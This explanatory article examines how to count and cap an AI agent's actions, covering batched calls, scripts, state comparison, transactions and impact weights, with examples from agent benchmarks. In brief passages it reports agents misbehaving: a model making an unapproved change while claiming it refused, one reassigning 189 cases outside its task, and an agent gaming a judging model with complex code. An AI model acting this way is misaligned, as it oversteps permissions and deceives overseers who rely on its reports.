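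Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used about half as many batches as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but more than five times as many individual actions. With a cap of 10 batches per task, Kimi would be within the limit on average and Gemini would exceed it. With a cap of 50 individual actions, Gemini would be well within the limit and Kimi would use more than twice the limit. Both would exceed a cap of 10 individual actions and stay well under a cap of 50 batches.

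The researchers ran this version of Kimi with only one tool call per response. Each call could still contain many actions, and Kimi averaged nearly 13 per batch. A cap of 10 batches would also have favoured Kimi, the weaker agent, which scored ten points lower than Gemini. Kimi took 305 seconds and cost $0.41 per task, compared with 127 seconds and $0.11 for Gemini.

The other two rows show that model responses can't replace either of the other units. Meta's Muse Spark often put several tool calls into one response, so it had far more batches than responses. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had more responses than individual actions because many of its responses contained no action.

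These are averages, and a quota applies to each task separately. An agent that averages 8.92 batches may need 20 for a difficult task, so an operator can't determine from the table how many tasks a cap of 10 would interrupt.

An agent can stay under a cap in one run of a task and exceed it in another. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra clean up film titles in a spreadsheet five times. It succeeded every time, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches. It entered formulas row by row in the longest run and filled all the rows at once in the shortest. A cap of five batches would have stopped three of the five successful runs. Most tasks varied less, with a typical gap of one batch between an agent's longest and shortest runs.

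The computer's speed also affects the count. When the researchers made the desktop respond faster, GPT-6 Astra used about 40 per cent more batches and individual actions for almost the same score. Screenshots arrived before the applications had updated, so the agent waited or looked again. An operator who sets a cap from test runs should therefore use the same computer setup the agent will have in use, and measure again after changing it.

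An individual action can be divided into smaller units. Typing a string counts as one action whatever its length, so an agent that types a complete refund script into a terminal window and presses Enter has performed two actions.

### What a share of tool calls measures

Researchers who study agents across many companies also have to choose a unit, and their choice affects how dangerous agents appear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the individual tool call for agents that outside developers build on Claude, because Anthropic can't reliably tell which of a developer's requests belong to the same session. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, and Claude classified each one using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

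By this method, 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic manually checked some of the classifications and found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent figure is probably too high. Claude also couldn't distinguish real work from tests, or detect human review that took place later in a customer's own systems.

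The shares are also calculated over calls, so an agent that makes many calls counts for more than one that makes few. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit and test the same file dozens of times. Suppose a coding agent makes 990 calls, all reversible, and a support agent makes 10, of which 8 send emails and are irreversible. The irreversible calls are 0.8 per cent of all calls but 80 per cent of the support agent's, and half the agents have done something irreversible.

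The share of calls with human involvement depends on the same weighting. It was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. Complex tasks probably take more calls, so they count for more in the overall figure of 73 per cent. If each task counted once, the overall figure would probably be higher.

Bundling can change the share of irreversible calls even when the work stays the same. Suppose a log contains 999 harmless calls plus the refund job, and refunds and emails count as irreversible. The irreversible share is 0.1 per cent (1 call in 1,000) if the agent does the job with one script, and 7.4 per cent (80 in 1,079) if it makes 80 separate calls.

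Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and measures how long Claude works per "turn". A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. It can contain many model responses, whereas OpenAI's `max_turns` setting counts each response as a turn. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. A cap of 20 Claude Code turns could therefore allow 15 minutes of work if each turn lasted 45 seconds, or 15 hours if each lasted 45 minutes.

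A later Anthropic study counts by session and covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Counting this way gives a short conversation the same weight as one with a thousand tool calls, which is better for describing how people use an agent but worse for estimating how much the agent does.

An operator shouldn't use the 0.8 per cent figure to set a quota. At that rate, an average agent making 20 tool calls a day would make one irreversible call about every six days. But a support agent whose main job is to email customers could make 20 irreversible calls in a morning.

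## Putting more work into each counted action

Agents routinely put many operations into one tool call, mostly because it saves time and money. An operator has to know how they do this before deciding where to count.

### Batches, bulk operations and scripts

A batch is the easiest kind of bundling to count because the software can count the actions on the list before carrying out any of them.

A bulk operation is one command that applies to many things at once, and its text may not show how many. *Code4Scene* (Ye, Mantri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 tools for building three-dimensional scenes in Unreal Engine, software for making video games. One tool deletes a single object by name. Another deletes every object the agent has added so far, using the same call for ten objects or a thousand. Counting service calls doesn't help here, because the engine also receives only one request.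 To count the deletions, the operator has to compare the scene before and after the call.

The number of actions a script takes may depend on the data it reads. For example, if an agent writes a script to refund every order more than ten days late, the agent and the operator may not know how many refunds the script will issue until it has read the orders.

Agents can also save working code as functions and reuse it in later scripts, as Anthropic describes in a post about connecting agents to outside tools. A support agent that had saved its refund script could do the whole job next month with one short line of code. The shop's unchanged quota of 20 tool calls would then allow more work each month.

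### Counting the calls inside a script

Whether an operator can count what a script does depends partly on who runs it. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a service in which Anthropic runs the script but the operator's own software still carries out every tool call. For the 40 refunds, it would work like this:

1. The shop marks its refund and email tools as tools that code may call.
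2. Claude writes a Python program that calls the refund tool and then the email tool for each customer. Anthropic runs the program in a container, which is a closed-off computing environment.
3. At the first refund, the program pauses. Anthropic's API sends the shop's software a tool call with the customer and the amount, and a `caller` field that identifies the program run behind it.
4. The shop's software pays the refund and returns the result. The program continues to the next call, and Claude does not receive the result.
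5. When the program ends, Claude receives only what the program printed, and writes its report.

Because the program pauses before each refund, the shop's software can refuse the twenty-first, but it has to count refunds rather than API replies. If the program makes its calls one at a time, the API sends 81 replies, one for each of the 80 pauses and a last one with the report. Claude writes something new only in the first and the last. The table compares this with a setup in which the shop runs the script itself.

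| What the shop counts | Anthropic runs the script | The shop runs the script |
|---|---|---|
| Model responses | 2 | 2 |
| Replies from Anthropic's API | 81 | 2 |
| Tool calls in those replies | 81 | 1 |
| Service calls | 80 | 80 |

The 81 tool calls in the middle column include the one that started the program. The shop can use the `caller` field to exclude that call and count only the refunds and emails. Anthropic also counts each call from a script individually toward its rate limits, which cap how fast a customer may use the service.

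If the shop runs the script, the API's replies contain a single tool call with code in it. The shop can still count refunds by putting a counter inside the function that issues them. A script that contacts the payment service directly with a stored password would bypass that counter, and only the payment service would have a complete record.

Stopping at the cap takes care even when the shop receives every call. The program waits about four minutes for a result, so if the software holds the twenty-first refund for a manager's approval and the manager takes longer than that, the call times out and Claude typically tries again. The shop should instead refuse the call immediately with an error and let the agent resume after approval. It should also match each retry to the original request so that it doesn't pay or count the same refund twice.

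Several calls can also arrive together because operators can't turn off parallel tool calls in this mode. An agent with two units of quota left might request five refunds at once, so the software has to reserve a unit for each refund before it pays any of them.

A shop that doesn't want this can keep the default setting, under which Claude is not supposed to call the refund tool from scripts. Anthropic says only that Claude is "guided" to follow that setting, so the shop's software should still check the `caller` field and reject refund requests that come from code.

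A token budget has the same weakness as a cap on tool calls. Anthropic estimates that calling ten tools directly uses roughly ten times as many tokens as calling them from a script that returns a summary. An agent that switched to scripts could therefore do much more work within the same token budget.

### How much work one call can hold

Robots are good for measuring this because it is fairly clear when an arm has moved. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots in two ways. In one, the model moved the arm or closed the gripper through ordinary tool calls. In the other, it wrote short pieces of Python, called cells, that could run the same operations, check the results and try again. Each version attempted the same 700 task instances once, with a cap of 40 model calls per attempt, or 100 for multi-stage kitchen tasks.

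A cell ran 2.1 physical operations on average, such as moves, grasps and gripper commands. A model call in the version with ordinary tool calls averaged 0.65, since many calls only took measurements or read files. At those averages, a cap of 40 calls allows 84 physical operations with cells and 26 with ordinary tool calls.

The version with cells also succeeded more often, at 71.7 per cent against 63.1 per cent. It solved 96 instances that the tool-calling version did not, and in 52 of those the tool-calling version had run out of calls. The tool-calling version solved 36 that the version with cells did not. Si and colleagues note that their cap limits model calls, not robot operations. That is reasonable for comparing what the two versions cost to run, but a factory could not rely on the same cap to limit how often an arm moves.

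The tool-calling agent could also have bundled its movements, since it could make several calls in one response, but it mostly bundled measurements. Of its 1,907 responses with several calls, 1,441 looked up groups of points in space, and only 45 ran two acting tools together. This makes sense because a measurement leaves the scene unchanged, while a movement can fail and spoil the next one.

Code made it safer to combine movements because the program could check each result. In 19 per cent of cells, an action depended on an earlier result. One cell moved the arm above a bowl and tried to grasp the bowl only if the arm had arrived. The refund script could similarly stop at the first failed payment. But a script runs only the checks that the model wrote into it, so it would probably not detect that the customer list was last year's.

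*Code4Scene* shows that a tool count can completely miss this kind of work. Ye and colleagues gave their agents a named tool for moving, rotating or resizing an object, and another for running Python scripts. They then searched the scripts from 16 construction tasks for commands that change an object's position, rotation or size.

| Agent | Scripts submitted | Scripts the researchers could parse | Scripts with such edits | Calls to the named tool |
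|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 884 | 883 | 171 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 832 | 384 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 969 | 969 | 223 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,403 | 1,402 | 425 | 0 |

A quota on the named tool would have counted no edits by any of the four. Counting scripts that contain an edit is better, but a script that moves one chair still counts the same as one that moves 500. The search covered the scripts agents submitted, not their results, so some of these edits may have failed. Gemini's low figure is unreliable because the researchers could parse fewer than half of its scripts.

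### Forbidding bundles

An operator could instead require one action at a time. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on the 50 desktop tasks from their comparison of agents. They ran GPT-6 Astra at a very high reasoning setting, first with its usual batches of actions and then with one action at a time. In the second setup, the software rejected any request with more than one action and blocked the next action until the agent had taken a new screenshot.

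| Average per task | Batches allowed | One action per screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Batches | 7.14 | 16.50 |
| Individual actions | 19.90 | 16.50 |
| Tokens generated | 2,060 | 2,559 |
| Time | 127 seconds | 183 seconds |

The rule did not lower the score. It made the agent 44 per cent slower and increased its output by 24 per cent, but cut the number of individual actions by 17 per cent, perhaps because the agent could see after each step whether the next one was still necessary. On average, a cap of 10 batches would have allowed the version without the rule and stopped the version with it, although the version with the rule took fewer individual actions.

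Being able to stop an agent between any two actions is worth an extra minute per task if the agent makes payments, but probably not if it fills in spreadsheets all day. Aggarwal and colleagues advise developers to batch actions whenever the agent doesn't need the screenshots in between.

Banning only some forms of bundling can lead an agent to bundle actions in another way. The researchers also compared two versions of Kimi K3. One was limited to one tool call per response, though that call could still contain many actions, and the other could make several calls.

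| Kimi's reasoning effort | Actions per task, several calls allowed | Actions per task, one call allowed | Actions per batch, several calls allowed | Actions per batch, one call allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.00 | 55.10 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| High | 60.20 | 113.60 | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| Maximum | 53.58 | 61.24 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

At every setting, Kimi did more per batch, and more in total, when it was limited to one call per response. The test compared software settings rather than quotas, so it isn't evidence that Kimi was trying to get round a limit. But it suggests that an operator who restricts the number of calls should also look at what each call contains.

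### Whether quotas cause bundling

Most of the bundling that researchers have observed can be explained by the time and money it saves, since a script avoids many model responses. Anthropic reports that letting Claude call tools from code cut billed input tokens by about 38 per cent on a project-management test with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On a test of customer-service conversations, where each turn needs only one or two calls, the same method raised costs by about 8 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to use scripts for long, repetitive jobs even without a quota.

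A quota is very unlikely to be why agents in the scene-building tasks edited objects inside scripts. Ye and colleagues allowed 800 tool calls per construction task, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 81.4 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 115.9, so both had about 700 calls to spare. It would be wrong to call the scripted editing evasion, although it has the same effect on a quota.

A more direct test is to show an agent its remaining allowance and watch what it does. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each tool had its own budget, and after every tool result the agent was shown how many calls it had used and how many remained. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

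| Budget per tool | Display | Searches per question | Pages opened per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |

With a budget of 10, the agent used more of its budget and answered more questions correctly when it could see how much was left. When it couldn't see this, raising the budget from 30 to 100 barely changed the number of searches, because the agent usually stopped for reasons other than reaching the limit.

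The display also included the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources", which may explain some of the increase. An operator who wants an agent to do less should probably leave it out. The experiment offers little evidence about bundling more work into each call, because a search takes only one query and a page visit opens only one page.

Agents that can't see a quota may also use it badly. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, let seven models decide when to search the web. On 500 questions about people, places and other entities, one small Llama model searched every time and a Mistral model never did. To study the effect of a limited number of searches, the researchers took the first *K* questions on which a model chose to search and compared them with the *K* questions on which searching would have helped most. A hard stop at a quota also lets through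 whichever actions come first. If the shop's agent reaches its quota after 20 refunds, the first 20 customers on the list get their money, and they may not be the ones who have waited longest.

Training under a cap can also change how a model works. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 45 robot task instances, rewarding only success and limiting each attempt to 24 cells. Before training, the model typically wrote nine cells in one response without seeing the result of the first. After training, it typically wrote one cell, read the result and then wrote the next. On tasks outside the training set, where the cap was 40 or 100 cells, the share of attempts that ended unsuccessfully at the cap fell from 52.7 to 10.5 per cent, and the success rate rose from 18.8 to 44.1 per cent.

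This model learned to use fewer counted units by working more carefully, as an operator would hope. It was rewarded only for success, so the cap may have had little to do with the change. The number of cells also doesn't show whether the model began putting more into each one.

None of these experiments both varied a visible cap on calls and measured how much work went into each call. To find out whether quotas cause bundling, a researcher could run the same tasks with no cap, with a cap the agent doesn't know about, and with a cap it does know about. If the number of operations per call rose only when the agent knew about the cap, the agent would be adapting to it. This need not be dishonest, because an agent that is told to use at most 20 tool calls and does the job in one has followed its instructions.

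### Fishing days and monthly requests

People have long adapted to similar limits. To protect a fish stock, fisheries managers sometimes limit the number of days boats may spend at sea. A day at sea, like a tool call, can include more or less work, so a boat owner can catch more per day with a stronger engine, a larger net or better sonar.

Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the Creeping Increase of Vessels' Fishing Power*, collected published estimates of this growth and found that fishing power typically rises 2 to 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a limit of 100 days would after 20 years allow as much fishing as 149 to 219 days did at the start. To keep the total constant, managers would have to cut the number of days by nearly the same percentage every year.

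Not all of this growth is a response to limits, since boat owners also buy better equipment where nobody restricts their days at sea. Agents will likewise do more per call as models and tools improve, so a cap on calls needs regular review even if no agent tries to get round it. The European Union has set some of its fishing limits in kilowatt-days, which multiply days at sea by engine power and so account for a bigger engine but not for better sonar.

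Companies that sell coding agents have had a similar problem with pricing. Until June 2025, the standard $20 monthly plan for the coding tool Cursor included 500 fast requests. The company then replaced them with $20 worth of model use, charged at the model providers' prices. It explained in July that newer models could use more tokens per request on longer tasks, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Agents had become able to do more work in one request, so the old plan failed without users having to game it.

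Charging for tokens let the seller cover the cost of running the models. It wouldn't solve the shop's problem, because a script that refunds 40,000 customers takes hardly any more tokens to write than one that refunds 40.

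## Counting what the agent has changed

The refund script and the 80 separate calls change the same 120 records. An operator can count those changes by comparing the records before and after the agent worked. Researchers use this method, called state comparison, to test whether agents complete tasks correctly. A quota requires a number, not a pass or fail, so the operator also has to decide what counts as one change and which changes to leave out.

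### Comparing the records

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, tested agents on copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and kept each copy's data in a database. A database stores records as rows in tables, such as a table of messages. Each column holds one field, such as the sender, and a primary key, such as a message number, identifies the row. Their comparison works like this:

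1. Copy every table before the agent starts (T_before) and again after it finishes (T_after).
2. List the rows that are new, the rows that are gone, and the rows that have the same key but different contents.
3. Ignore fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update.
4. Attribute everything else to the agent. This is safe because each run has a fresh database that nobody else can touch.

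For a quota, the operator would then count the list. The researchers write the new rows, those in the later copy but not the earlier one, as T_after \ T_before, and the deleted rows as T_before \ T_after. An operator who borrows these formulas should apply them to keys, not whole rows. Otherwise a changed order would count three times, as a new row, a deleted row and an update.

The count doesn't depend on what the agent reports. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on simulated customer-service and IT-support work and compared the databases afterwards. In one task, a change to an IT system needed a board's approval. Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs while saying it had refused. Someone who read only the agent's messages would have counted no changes in those runs.

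Records can also show what happened after a timeout. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) distinguishes between an action, its actual effect, and what the agent observes, so its scoring can detect when the agent has duplicated an effect.

The comparison software can also have faults. Before the experiment in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database and required their software to detect the damage. A shop can do the same by changing three test orders by hand and checking that the counter reports three changes.

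### Which changes belong in the count

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a form of insurance in which an agent pays a charge for each risky action before taking it. The scheme needs a definition of the actions it covers. Chen calls an action *side-effect-bearing* if it meets two conditions:

- Compared with doing nothing, it alters what is likely to happen to at least one outside record that the contract designates.
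- The agent can't freely and instantly undo the change by itself, within limits on time and cost that the contract sets.

In symbols, the first condition is

P(s′ | do(a)) ≠ P(s′ | do(nothing)),

where s′ is the next state of the designated records and do(a) means that the agent takes action *a*. The records can include ledgers, databases, messages to other people, legal commitments, security permissions and live systems. Refunds and emails therefore qualify, but the model's reasoning does not.

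Chen compares the action with doing nothing, while Pysklo and colleagues compare the records with their earlier state. If the warehouse marks an order as shipped while the agent is working, the order's record changes, but it would have changed without the agent. Chen's condition is also about probabilities, so a refund request that times out still meets it, because sending the request made a payment more likely.

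The second condition keeps trivial changes out of the count, such as saving a draft that the agent can delete a second later, but it can also exempt too much. In Khurdi's approval task, the agent could reset the changed field at once, but Khurdi points out that it would still have made the change without approval. An operator should therefore count changes that need permission even when the agent can easily reverse them.

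An operator can use Chen's definition to decide whether to count an action, but not how many units it uses. Chen's unit is a tool call with outside consequences, so the whole refund script would be one side-effect-bearing action. An operator could use the definition to choose which records to watch, and the comparison to count the changes to them.

### Transactions as actions

A database transaction is a group of operations that the database completes entirely or not at all. Suppose the shop's software has to create a refund record and mark the order as refunded. If the second step fails, the database also undoes the first, which programmers call rolling back. If both succeed, the database commits the transaction, making the changes permanent.

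A committed transaction is a natural candidate to count as one action because it has a definite beginning and end and leaves no work half-finished. It resembles the elementary process in function point counting, which must also leave the business in a consistent state.

Whoever writes the program decides where a database transaction starts and stops. A script that issues 40 refunds could commit after each one or only once at the end. If the agent writes the script, it effectively chooses how many transactions it uses. An ordinary transaction also can't include an outside bank or mail service, so rolling it back doesn't return money or unsend an email.

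Transactions are more useful for enforcing a quota than for counting changes. The database can make the changes provisionally, count the affected rows and roll everything back if the total is over the cap. This avoids the main practical drawback of state comparison, which is that the count normally comes after the changes take effect. For payments and emails, the shop could have the script write its requests to a waiting list in the database and send them only after the transaction commits.

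### The refund job at several resolutions

Suppose the shop keeps its refunds, orders and messages in three tables of one database. A refund row has five fields and a message row has four. Each refund also changes two fields in the customer's order. The table compares the script with the 80 separate calls, assuming the shop compares its records after every tool call.

| What counts as one change | One script | 80 separate calls |
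|---|---|---|
| A database that differs | 1 | 80 |
| A table that differs | 3 | 120 |
| A transaction, with one commit per tool call | 1 | 80 |
| A transaction, with one commit per service call | 80 | 80 |
| A row that differs | 120 | 120 |
| A field that differs | 440 | 440 |
| A new row in the refund table | 40 | 40 |

The field count is 440, made up of 40 × 5 for the refunds, 40 × 4 for the messages and 40 × 2 for the orders. The same work can count as anything from 1 to 440, depending on the unit. The larger units also have the old problem with bundling, because a table that differs in 40 rows counts the same as a table that differs in one.

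Counting changed rows or fields gives the same result for both methods, but that result depends on the design of the database. If a developer adds a table that logs every change to an order, the row count rises from 120 to 160 even though the agent does nothing new. Counting only new rows in the refund table avoids this because it tracks something the shop cares about and leaves out the log entries. It still can't prevent splitting, since each part of a divided refund gets its own row.

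### What agent benchmarks treat as one change

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses the whole database as the unit. Its agents serve simulated customers who want to return goods or change flights. An agent passes if its messages contain the required information and the final database is identical to the single correct outcome. It can make any number of lookups. Requiring identical databases should also catch unrelated changes, although Pysklo and colleagues describe the check as covering only the target records.

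The check proved unreliable as a test of skill. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35 per cent. The agent that did nothing could pass because some tasks ask for a change that the airline's rules forbid. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, report that faulty and ambiguous airline tasks also made the rate at which leading agents solved a task in all five attempts appear nearly 50 per cent too low.

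Neither problem rules out state comparison for a quota. An agent that changed nothing should use no units, whether it was right to refuse the task or failed to start it. A quota also doesn't need the correct final database that benchmark designers find hard to write.

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) simulates nine everyday apps with 101 database tables. *ProST* (2025) explains that AppWorld's evaluators check the final database against several hand-written assertions, all of which must hold. AppWorld also checks for collateral damage, meaning changes the task did not call for. An assertion is a poor unit for a quota, because "every late order has a refund" is one assertion whether there are 4 late orders or 4,000.

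Checks on a few fields can miss most of the damage. In Khurdi's approval task, the benchmark's original checks covered only whether a fault report had been reopened and whether the change request still had its old status. Three models that Khurdi held back for the main test caused damage in 20 runs. In 18 of these, they altered other fields, such as the description or the closing notes, and the original checks missed all 18. Across all seven models with reported results on this task, the checks missed 19 of 39 damaging runs.

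Pysklo and colleagues close this gap by requiring an assertion to account for every difference. Each assertion names a table, a type of change and an expected number of rows. If any other row changes, the agent scores zero for the task. They therefore count by row, and the same form of rule could allow a job to create at most 20 refund rows and change nothing else except the matching orders.

Some differences between runs come from the software rather than the agent's choices. For example, two correct runs may produce different random identifiers for the same new order. *AgentSkiller* (2026) deals with this by comparing the agent's changes with those of a correct solution, both measured from the same starting point.

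*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) checks individual actions instead of the final state. Its agents use 101 tools in simulated phone apps, and developers label each tool as "read" or "write". Agents can read freely, but each write has to match one in a reference solution. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges the wording. On 450 hand-labelled runs, this method's verdicts agreed with the labels 98 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a language model judging alone.

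That is good evidence that the software can recognise a successful run, though it doesn't show that people would agree on the number of changes. When the researchers used an early version of the checker to train an agent, which gave the agent a reason to cheat, it learned to fill its answers with complex code that led the judging model to approve wrong ones. An added style check stopped this. Counting rows needs no judging model and, unlike counting write calls, reflects the size of a bulk operation.

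### Changes that leave no difference

Suppose the support agent replaces a customer's bank details, sends a refund to the new account and then restores the old details. A comparison at the end of the job shows the refund but not the temporary change. If the agent edits an address three times, the count is one because the comparison includes only the original and final versions.

The remedy is to compare more often. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *SWE-MILE* when training coding agents. Their software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of all the project's files, before and after each action. If the hashes differ, it repeats the action in a second copy of the project and runs the tests there. An agent that breaks a working function and later repairs it therefore gets a penalty and then a reward, even though the project ends as it began. Comparing hashes shows only that something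 changed, so a quota would still need a list of the differences.

Comparing after every tool call still misses a change that a script makes and reverses in one run. A change log can catch it, because the database adds an entry each time it changes a record. The bank details would appear in the log twice, once when they were changed and once when they were restored.

The operator has to decide whether a restoration uses a unit. If it does, an agent near its cap has a reason to leave its mistakes in place. A sensible rule is that a restoration uses no units but doesn't give back the unit used by the original change. An agent that kept making and undoing the same change would then still reach its cap.

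Reading is harder to count this way, because an agent could read 40,000 customer records without changing any of them. If it then emailed the whole list to a stranger, the shop would gain one message record, the same as for a thank-you note. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* was meant to measure whether agents disclosed protected rows, but that measure was not built.

A separate quota on rows read is a partial remedy. The database can count the customer records it returns to the agent, and the mail service can count recipients. Neither count measures how much private information the agent put into a message, so an operator worried about leaks should also restrict which records the agent can read.

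### Changes with other causes

Business software often reacts to one change by making others. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this on ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT support. Their setup had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. They recorded each changed field as a table, a column, an old value and a new value. In one example, a single update request produced 88 entries in four tables, which would be more than four times a quota of 20 field changes.

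An operator can leave out follow-on changes by counting only the fields that the agent's request set directly. This suits a quota on how much the agent does, but it can hide harm. In another of the researchers' examples, an agent assigns a user one device too many. In response, a workflow lowers the user's security clearance, and a second workflow then removes the devices that require the higher clearance. The direct count includes only the assignment.

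If follow-on changes count towards the quota, an agent may not know how many units its next action will use, which would stop it from planning around the cap. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the resulting changes with less than 30 per cent accuracy, though newer models may do better. Showing agents the log of changes helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 30 per cent of tasks without breaking a constraint when it could see each change, and 4 per cent when it saw only the tools' replies. Gupta and colleagues warn that detailed logs can be slow and expensive, and often require special access.

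Other people's work can inflate the count too. If a colleague edits 15 orders while the script is running, a simple comparison will count all 15 as the agent's. Benchmark designers avoid this by giving each run its own database, which a working shop can't do. The shop can instead give the agent its own account and count only the log entries under that account. This misses any changes the agent makes with someone else's password, so the shop should also look for changes that no known person's or program's work explains.

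The shop could also run the script on a copy of its database first. Nobody else would be working in the copy, so every difference would come from the script or the rules it triggered, and the shop would have a count before any customer received money. The count is only an estimate, because the live records may change before the real run.

### Rows of unequal importance

No way of counting changes can fix the remaining weakness, which is that a count ignores how serious each change is. In one of Khurdi's runs, a model from Mistral reassigned 189 customer cases that were outside its task. Khurdi still gave the run the lowest severity rating, because he rates each run by its single worst change and reassigning one case is minor. A row count would have shown the scale of this mistake. But it would also have rated the run 189 times as high as one that permanently deleted a single service agreement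 record, a change Khurdi puts in the most serious class. Khurdi decided against combining the two measures because that would need "a defensible exchange rate between breadth and kind".

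## Weighing actions by their impact

An operator who wants a deletion to use more of the quota than a lookup has to give each action a weight. The simplest way is a fixed table of weights, in which a lookup might count as 0 units, an email as 1 and a deletion as 50. The alternative is to estimate what each action changes, or how much harm it could do, and set its weight accordingly.

### A price list for computation

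Anyone can submit a program to the blockchain Ethereum, and every computer in the network runs it. Every primitive operation has a price in "gas", and each block of transactions has a gas limit, so gas works as a quota as well as a fee. Storing a value costs 20,000 gas, far more than most operations. *Broken Metre*, a talk about attacks on the system, explains that the price is high because every computer in the network has to keep a copy. The network charges for each operation as it runs, so a program that stores 40 values is charged 20,000 gas 40 times.

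The price of an operation should match the work it causes, but in 2016 Ethereum charged too little for some operations. Attackers exploited one called EXTCODESIZE, which reports the size of another program's code and makes each computer on the network read from its disk. By repeating it, they could slow the whole network for little money. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) explained that such requests were slow because finding one account took eight or nine database lookups, each of which could need any number of disk operations.

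As a stopgap, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) advised miners, who assemble the blocks, to lower the gas limit to 500,000. It then raised the gas charges that had been too low. The security firm ChainSecurity reports that the charge for reading a stored value rose from 50 gas to 200. Under the temporary limit, that would have cut the number of reads that fit in a block from 10,000 to 2,500.

One correction wasn't enough, because reads kept getting slower as the database grew. When developers proposed raising the price again, ChainSecurity's engineers found existing programs that depended on the old price and might stop working. *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (2019) timed real transactions and found that gas still reflected disk access poorly.

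A shop that assigns weights to its agent's actions would also have to revise them, then check which routine jobs no longer fit the quota. Another limitation of gas is that it measures computing work, so sending a million coins uses as much gas as sending one. The shop could fix that by making a transaction's weight proportional to its value in euros, but fixed weights still wouldn't account for circumstances, so deleting a file would use as much of the quota whether or not anyone had a backup.

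### The cost of undoing an action

An action's weight can reflect the circumstances if it depends on what it would take to reverse the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes on this basis. The examples here are from the shop.

| Type of action | Cost of undoing it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | None | Looking up an order |
| Has an exact inverse | Usually small | Changing an address when the old one is on record |
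| Allows only compensation | Always more than zero | Emailing the wrong amount, then a correction |
| Allows no compensation | The effect is permanent | Sending a customer's details to a stranger |

Once the agent has acted, planning cannot avoid these consequences. *Revisable by Design* concludes that the only way to reduce them is to change the tools. For example, a mail tool that held each message for ten minutes would give the agent time to cancel a mistake.

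*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within budget *k* if the agent can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most *k*. The strictest version uses the worst-case cost rather than the average, and an agent can ask a human before taking any action that fails the test. This works well as a limit on each action, but adding up the costs of many actions needs more care, because a bank might recall 40 mistaken refunds in one request or require 40 separate ones.

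Even a lookup can be irreversible. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on "trap reads", where looking at something prevents a change that the agent still needs to make. A shop might have a similar trap if its fraud system locked a case as soon as anyone opened it, and it would be wrong to give every read a weight of zero there.

### Measuring lost possibilities

Price lists and undo costs both require someone to go through the actions in advance. Around 2018, researchers in reinforcement learning looked for a measure of impact that would work without a list of possible harms. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

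total reward = r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) first considers a penalty for making the baseline state hard to return to. Like a count of tool calls, this penalty can fail to reflect how much damage an agent does. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't restore the baseline, so the penalty is at its maximum and breaking another 99 adds nothing to it.

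Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent is already at y, smaller the more steps it needs to get there from x, and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss over all states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. If an action permanently cuts off 25 of 100 states and leaves the rest as easy to reach as before, and those 25 were each one easy step away, the penalty is close to 0.25.

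The result depends heavily on the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show how.

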